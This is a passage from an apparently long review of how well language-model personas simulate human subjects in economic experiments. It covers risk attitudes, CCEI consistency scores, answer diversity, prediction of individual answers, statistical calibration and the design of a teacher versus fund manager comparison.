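
- The average of 0.5^0.58 and 20^0.58 is about 3.18.
- Raising 3.18 to the power 1/0.58 gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.3.

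A chooser with this r takes the gamble, because its certainty equivalent of 7.3 is more than the sure payment of 6. With o1-mini's average r of 0.641, the certainty equivalent is 5.6, so she narrowly prefers the sure payment. With GPT-4o's average of 1.387, it is 1.7, so she would turn down the gamble even for a sure payment of 2.

### Errors in simulating real respondents

The table shows the average r in each city when the prompts were in English. The errors are the simulated averages minus the real ones.

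| City | Real | GPT-4o | Error | o1-mini | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | +0.967 | 0.641 | +0.221 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | +0.855 | 0.509 | −0.256 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | +0.515 | 0.802 | +0.492 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | +0.227 | 0.229 | +0.099 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the real respondents in every city, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than those in Hong Kong, which supplied most of the sample. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes both models as more risk-averse than people. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were closer to risk neutrality without a persona, so the same profiles might produce different errors with those models.

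The size of GPT-4o's error in Sydney and Hong Kong is uncertain. Anyone with an r above about 1.36 takes the sure payment in all nine of those lotteries, and GPT-4o's average estimates for the two cities, 1.387 and 1.620, are both above that. Always taking the sure payment would put a lower limit on r but no upper limit, so the exact estimate would depend heavily on the statistical method. GPT-4o was clearly too cautious, but the gap between its two estimates may not reflect a real difference between the simulated populations.

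The procedure may also have exaggerated any tendency the models had. Song and colleagues asked the models each question three times and kept the majority answer, while the real respondents answered only once. If a model picked the cautious option 70 per cent of the time, its majority answer would be cautious about 78 per cent of the time.

Differences between cities are hard to attribute to culture because the lotteries also differed. Respondents in Sydney and Hong Kong chose between a gamble and a sure payment, while those in Dhaka and Nanjing usually chose between two gambles. GPT-4o's errors were largest for Sydney and Hong Kong, so it may have favored sure payments regardless of its persona.

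Translating the prompts into Chinese raised GPT-4o's average r for Nanjing from 0.357 to 0.951, much further from the real value of 0.130. It raised o1-mini's only from 0.229 to 0.250.

Besides the profile, the prompts included a statement that the survey was about risk attitudes and an instruction to focus on differences in expected value. Taken literally, that instruction should have pushed the models towards risk neutrality, which makes GPT-4o's caution more surprising. Because of these additions, the errors reflect the whole prompt and not just the profile.

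### Consistency in the four experiments

None of the four studies reports a GARP test or a CCEI. Cho and colleagues repeated their questionnaire, and Gemini's default answers were the same all 100 times, but a model can repeat its answers exactly even if they are inconsistent with one another. Pham and colleagues tested one model's understanding of the rules and its sensitivity to wording. Dubedy's comparison of risk scores with bets is closer to a consistency test, but its interpretation depends on what the score means. An estimate of r doesn't show whether choices are consistent, and neither did Mei and colleagues' estimates of b.

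Song and colleagues could check the answers they already have for consistency. Three of the Sydney questions offer the same gamble against sure payments of 4, 6 and 8. Anyone who prefers a sure 4 to the gamble should also prefer a sure 6 and a sure 8, whatever their attitude to risk. The last Dhaka question offers a certain 8 or a certain 20, so everyone should choose the 20. The researchers could count each simulated respondent's violations and compare them with those of the real person behind the profile. This would show whether the models got only the level of caution wrong or also made choices that no attitude to risk could explain.

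## Using personas to simulate human subjects

Song and colleagues could measure their models' errors because each profile described a real person who had answered the same questions. Most persona experiments have no real answers to compare with the model's. A persona may move a model from one consistent pattern of choices to another without either pattern resembling the choices of the people the persona describes. Using simulated teachers as evidence about teachers therefore requires knowing how real teachers choose.

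### Differences between groups of people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave the risk version of the budget task to 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each person made 25 choices by clicking on a budget line and received the payoff from one of them. The mean CCEI was 0.881. The table shows how it differed between groups after a regression adjusts for the other characteristics.

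| Comparison | Difference in CCEI | Difference with mirror-image choices added |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.024 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| High compared with low education | +0.026 | +0.060 |
| Aged 65 or over compared with under 35 | −0.051 | −0.081 |
| Highest compared with lowest income group | +0.033 | +0.017 (not significant) |

The last column comes from a stricter test. Each account had the same chance of paying out, so if the exchange rates are swapped, a sensible chooser should swap the amounts put in each account. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each person's 25 choices and recalculated the CCEI for all 50. Someone who always puts every point in the same account scores 1 on the ordinary test but does badly on this one. The average fell from 0.881 on the ordinary test to 0.733 on the stricter one, and the gap between high and low education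 more than doubled.

If schooling makes this much difference to people, a model should score lower when prompted to act as someone with an elementary school education than as someone with a college education. But no persona detectably changed the CCEI in Wang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores were steady enough that a drop of 0.026 would have been detectable, so these two models seem to have failed to simulate the effect of schooling. Llama's scores varied too much to tell. Wang and colleagues could also apply the mirror-image test to their existing risk data, where the education personas might differ more.

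It is harder to say what the simulated scores should be. Chen and colleagues' American subjects averaged 0.980 on a similar risk task, almost 0.1 above the Dutch average. That gap is larger than any difference in the table and could come from differences between the samples or in how people entered their choices.

Group membership also predicts an individual's consistency poorly. Together, all the characteristics in the Dutch regression, including employment status and family composition, explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in scores. A realistic simulation would need modest differences between groups and much larger differences among individuals in the same group.

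Choi and colleagues' occupational categories cover only employment status, such as paid work and retirement. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence about a particular job. They asked 284 American physicians to make 50 choices between money for themselves and money for an anonymous American. They compared the physicians' choices with results from the same task for 993 ordinary US adults, 82 highly educated and well-paid adults, and 503 medical students.

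The physicians had a mean CCEI of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary adults. They were also more generous. Li and colleagues fitted the same utility function as Chen and colleagues, and found that 32 per cent of physicians gave the other person's payoff at least as much weight as their own. The share was 15 to 17 per cent in each of the other groups. Physicians therefore differ from other people in both preferences and consistency.

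Something other than practising medicine may make physicians different. Li and colleagues recruited them through the leaders of medical groups, and about half of the leaders they contacted took part. The physicians could also earn up to $250, the ordinary adults $50 and the medical students $25, because the researchers scaled the payments to wages. Education and income are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the physicians were more consistent and more altruistic than even the well-paid adults. They were also more altruistic than the medical students, which suggests that practising medicine might change people, but medicine may have attracted different people in earlier generations.

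Law students also favour efficiency (a larger total payoff) over equality (a smaller gap between the two people sharing the money) more often than other people do. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits studied 208 Yale Law School students between 2007 and 2013, according to *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. These students favoured efficiency by about four to one, Boston University reported. The ratio was about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, and American adults split roughly evenly. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Yale students divided money with another student rather than with a member of the public.

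A standard dictator game can't reveal this difference because each dollar given away costs the giver one dollar. The total never changes, so there is no trade-off between efficiency and equality. A law student persona could match real law students' gifts in that game without reproducing their most distinctive preference.

### Fifty subjects turned into personas

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) built personas from the same people they were comparing with the models. They asked 301 Americans 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a car manufacturer. One group only had to give valid answers, a second could earn a bonus by matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, and a third could earn one by giving a different answer from their partner's. Sixteen language models answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions,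 initially without personas.

The researchers measured diversity by the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If mᵣ of N answers are r, the rate is

Σᵣ mᵣ(mᵣ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

For example, if 40 of 50 answers are Toyota and 10 are Ford, the agreement rate is 67 per cent. The table shows the average rates across the 12 questions, with each model paired with a copy of itself.

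| Instruction | People | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Give a valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentives in the right direction, but their answers varied much less than people's. When the only requirement was to name a car manufacturer, the models answered Toyota 92 per cent of the time, while Ford, people's most common answer, made up 29 per cent of theirs.

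Ballestero and colleagues then picked 50 of the human subjects at random and made a persona from each subject's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. Their example is a 31-year-old white male teacher with a college education. They instructed the models to answer as this person realistically would and to avoid exaggerated stereotypes. Fourteen of the models answered every question once as each persona under each set of instructions.

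The personas made the models' answers more diverse, but a statistically significant gap from the human rates remained under all three sets of instructions. In pairs of different models, the personas did not help the two models give different answers, and made it harder for them to give matching ones.

The persona prompts also described the partner as a person instead of another language model. Ballestero and colleagues tested that change separately and found little effect, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. They did not test whether 50 different pieces of irrelevant text would have increased diversity just as much, so some of the improvement may come simply from varying the prompt rather than from what the model knows about teachers or 31-year-olds.

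For most questions, the models could list close to 100 valid answers. When the researchers asked them to pick one at random from their own list, two copies of a model agreed only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they were trying to give different answers. So a model can produce varied answers, but a realistic set of personas is not enough to make it do so.

Naming cars is very different from sharing money, so these results don't show how much the same 50 personas' gifts would vary. But GPT's social preferences in Chen and colleagues' budget tasks also varied far less than people's. A simulated sample that varies too little could miss small groups, such as people who give nothing, and would make averages look more precise than they are.

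### Predicting individual answers

A simulated sample could have the right averages and spread but still assign answers to the wrong people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested for this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If three people give away 0, 30 and 60 dollars, the average is 30 and their deviations are −30, 0 and 30. Predicting 30 for everyone gets the average right but doesn't distinguish the generous person from the selfish one.

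Ahn and colleagues examined four public datasets, mostly using predictions that earlier studies had released. In all four, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations, which they call de-meaned R², ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 per cent.

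Adding more detail to the personas improved the predictions slightly. In one dataset, de-meaned R² was 0.10 per cent with an empty persona, 2.19 per cent with demographic information, and 4.44 per cent with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Swapping predictions between participants reduced the last figure to almost nothing, so the model was using some information about the individual.

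Random fluctuations in people's answers explain only part of the shortfall. In another dataset, the same people answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation in their deviations was stable, so a perfect predictor could have reached a de-meaned R² of that size, while the language model reached 5.3 per cent.

Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro, and a general description of that person may not help predict either. The model recovered about a quarter of this variation on questions about policy support, but less than 1 per cent on the others. This suggests that a persona helps most when it contains information relevant to the question, although Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the other personas lacked that information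 or the model failed to use it.

Fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on human answers, had mixed effects. In one dataset, it made the simulated sample look more realistic by raising the typical spread of a model's predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the model predicted individuals less accurately, and the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

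Poor individual predictions matter less to a researcher who only wants to know whether teachers give more than fund managers on average. Demographic traits also explained little of the variation in real people's consistency, so a demographic persona could not predict individuals well. However, a model that has learned only the average answer to a question has no basis for predicting a difference between teachers and fund managers. A fair test would compare the model's predictions with a baseline that predicts the same average for both groups.

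Many published tests are less demanding than this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. Thirty-five checked only averages, and 11 also checked the spread of the answers. Six compared predictions with individuals' answers to several questions, but none reported whether the model did better than predicting the average for everyone.

### A plausible average from an implausible mixture

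A realistic average can also come from a mixture of unrealistic personas. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma as 16 personas that combined two age groups with three pairs of traits: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. Nakajima decided in advance that the personas' average cooperation rate would count as broadly realistic if it fell between 36 and 63 per cent.

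The panel passed in three of the four versions of the game and missed by about one percentage point in the other. But the eight personas that Nakajima expected to be cooperative cooperated 51 to 72 percentage points more often than the other eight. A researcher can move the average of such a mixed panel up or down by changing the proportions of the two groups. If half the personas cooperate 80 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, the panel averages 45 per cent even though no persona behaves like the average.

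A panel can also pass a test of its average while the effect the researcher cares about, such as its response to incentives, remains almost unknown. Nakajima varied the chance of another round from 10 to 90 per cent; a higher chance gives players more reason to cooperate. Cooperation in the first round rose by about 8 percentage points under both wordings of the rules, but the 95 per cent intervals ran from a fall of about 17 or 18 points to a rise of 33.

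By contrast, when GPT-4.1 had no persona, changing the wording and position of one sentence raised cooperation from none of 40 choices to 37. The study covers only one model and 16 short personas, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But a passing average is weak evidence that a panel will respond to a new treatment as people would.

### Other facts that a persona implies

A persona can change more than the trait a researcher wants to study. The words "fund manager" may lead a model to simulate someone richer, older and more likely to be male than a teacher. If simulated fund managers give away less of $100 than simulated teachers do, the cause could be any of these differences or the prompt's list of duties.

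Whether this is a problem depends on the research question. Real fund managers differ from real teachers in income and other ways. A researcher describing the two groups should keep those differences, but one studying the effect of the job itself must separate that effect from the effects of income and the other differences. Li and colleagues tried to do this by comparing physicians with medical students and well-paid adults. With personas, the researcher has to build the separation into the prompts.

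Specifying the same age, sex and income for both jobs helps, but it can introduce new assumptions. A fund manager who earns a teacher's salary is unusual, and a model might respond as if he were new to the job, unsuccessful or working for a charity. Testing several backgrounds would show whether the result depends on one odd combination.

The experimental treatment can also change the person the model imagines. Nakajima cites Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that this can happen even when the persona's text stays the same. For example, suppose a researcher asks simulated teachers to divide either $10 or $10,000. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the two groups of teachers similar on average. A model might instead imagine an ordinary teacher in the first case and a wealthy one in the second. The difference in their gifts would then reflect both the stakes and the change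 in who is being simulated.

Personas may also reproduce an outsider's view of a group. Journalists, novelists and critics write much of the text about fund managers, and a model that learns from this text may learn fund managers' reputation more thoroughly than their behaviour. Telling the model to avoid exaggerated stereotypes, as Ballestero and colleagues did, doesn't tell it how fund managers actually choose. Researchers could test for this problem by asking ordinary people to guess what fund managers do. If the model's answers resemble these guesses more than fund managers' real choices, the model is probably reproducing their reputation.

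### Pilot studies and evidence about people

These problems matter much less when researchers don't treat the simulated answers as data about people. Horton and colleagues proposed running studies on simulated subjects first, to find ideas worth testing on humans. A simulation might reveal an ambiguous instruction or a set of exchange rates that cannot distinguish two theories. Simulations cost little to run, and researchers can use the human experiment to correct any errors in them.

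A pilot can still do harm if a researcher drops a test because of its results. Suppose Li and colleagues had first tried physician personas and found no change in the CCEI, as Wang and colleagues found for the occupation personas they tested. They might have dropped the consistency test and never learned that human physicians scored 0.10 higher than other adults. Finding no effect in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to cancel a human experiment, although an unexpected result is a reason to run one.

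Claims about people need stronger evidence. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that showing a model matches people in one setting does not justify substituting it for people in another, because the check cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting. A model may also have memorised the results of a well-known experiment, in which case matching them would not show that it can predict the results of a new one.

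The evidence they review is partly encouraging. In two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effects had correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the models tended to exaggerate the effects. In one collection, by Cui and colleagues (2025), models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. This is particularly worrying for persona studies, where a researcher might compare dozens of jobs and find that many appear to differ.

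Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with a sample of human ones. In a simple version, the researcher simulates each human participant and also simulates a much larger number of people from the same population. The estimate of the population average is then

Ȳ + w·(F̄_all − F̄_matched),

where Ȳ is the human participants' average, F̄_matched is the average of their simulated counterparts, F̄_all is the average of the large simulated sample, and w is a weight that the researcher chooses.

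Suppose real teachers give away 28 dollars on average, their simulated versions give 44, and the large simulated sample gives 45. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 29 dollars. The model's tendency to give too much cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The simulations correct only for the possibility that the teachers in the human sample are slightly less generous than those in the population. This works only if the participants are a random sample of that population, or if the researcher can adjust for the differences.

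The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n human participants provide about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) would without the simulations, where R² is the squared correlation between people's answers to that question and their simulated counterparts' answers. If R² were 4.44 per cent, as in Ahn and colleagues' dataset with full personas, 1,000 people would provide the precision of about 1,046. At 10.8 per cent, the highest of their four results, they would provide the precision of about 1,121. Calibration makes simulated subjects safer to use, but at current accuracy they replace few real ones. Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest.

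Wang and colleagues advise researchers to leave personas out unless the research question requires them. This is sensible, since a persona added only to make the prompt more lifelike can change the result. Without a persona, the model shows its default behaviour, usually that of a helpful assistant, and researchers should describe it that way rather than as the behaviour of a neutral human subject.

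### Comparing simulated teachers with fund managers

To find out whether simulated teachers and fund managers differ in the same way as real ones, a researcher does need personas. The main comparison should be between the two jobs, not between each job and the default assistant. The table lists the prompts the researcher could use to interpret a difference.

| System message | What it helps to establish |
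|---|---|
| Default role, with no job | How the model chooses without a persona |
| Default role and job title | The effect of the job title |
| Default role, job title and duties | The additional effect of the duties |
| Default role and neutral text as long as the duties | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Default role, job title and identical age, sex and income | Whether assumptions about background explain the difference |

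The rest of the wording, including words such as "helpful", should be the same in each prompt, and the two lists of duties should be the same length. O*NET, the database that Mei and colleagues used, includes tasks for both jobs, but the researcher would probably have to shorten one list.

Every simulated subject should then complete the 25-round social budget task. The same choices provide both preference estimates and a CCEI, so the researcher can see which a persona changed. The chooser's own account should be listed first in half of the runs and second in the other half. If the CCEI falls towards the level of random choice, the preference estimates no longer mean much. If the model splits its points in proportion to the exchange rates under both personas, it may be doing arithmetic and ignoring the assigned occupation.

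The researcher also needs several paraphrases of each persona, because repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers. Suppose average gifts vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, and individual runs of the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 10. A thousand runs of one wording would leave a standard error of about 5 dollars for the persona's average. Ten wordings with 100 runs each would reduce it to about 1.60 dollars with the same total number of runs. In Nakajima's data, for example, each persona tended to repeat its own behaviour, so 96 games provided roughly as much information as 16 to 18 independent ones.

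The human part of the study would be the most expensive. If teachers and fund managers vary as much as Chen and colleagues' human subjects did, the researcher would need about 65 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in the weight on their own payoff. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 260 of each. The participants should see the same exchange rates and description of the recipient as the model. The researcher also has to decide whether to pay both groups the same or scale the payments to their wages, as Li and colleagues did. The prompts should state the amounts that the participants are offered.

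The researcher could build a persona from each participant's job, age, sex and income, then compare the simulated sample with the human one. The first check should be whether the simulated difference between jobs matches the human difference, in both preferences and consistency, within a margin of error chosen in advance. The researcher should then compare the spread within each job and check whether the model predicts individuals better than the overall human average does. A separate group of people could also guess how teachers and fund managers would choose, to test whether the model has learned more than the reputations of those jobs.

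If a researcher tries enough wordings of a persona prompt, one of them will probably match the human results by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the final prompts using data from half of the human participants, then test those prompts against data from the other half, with the same version of the model.
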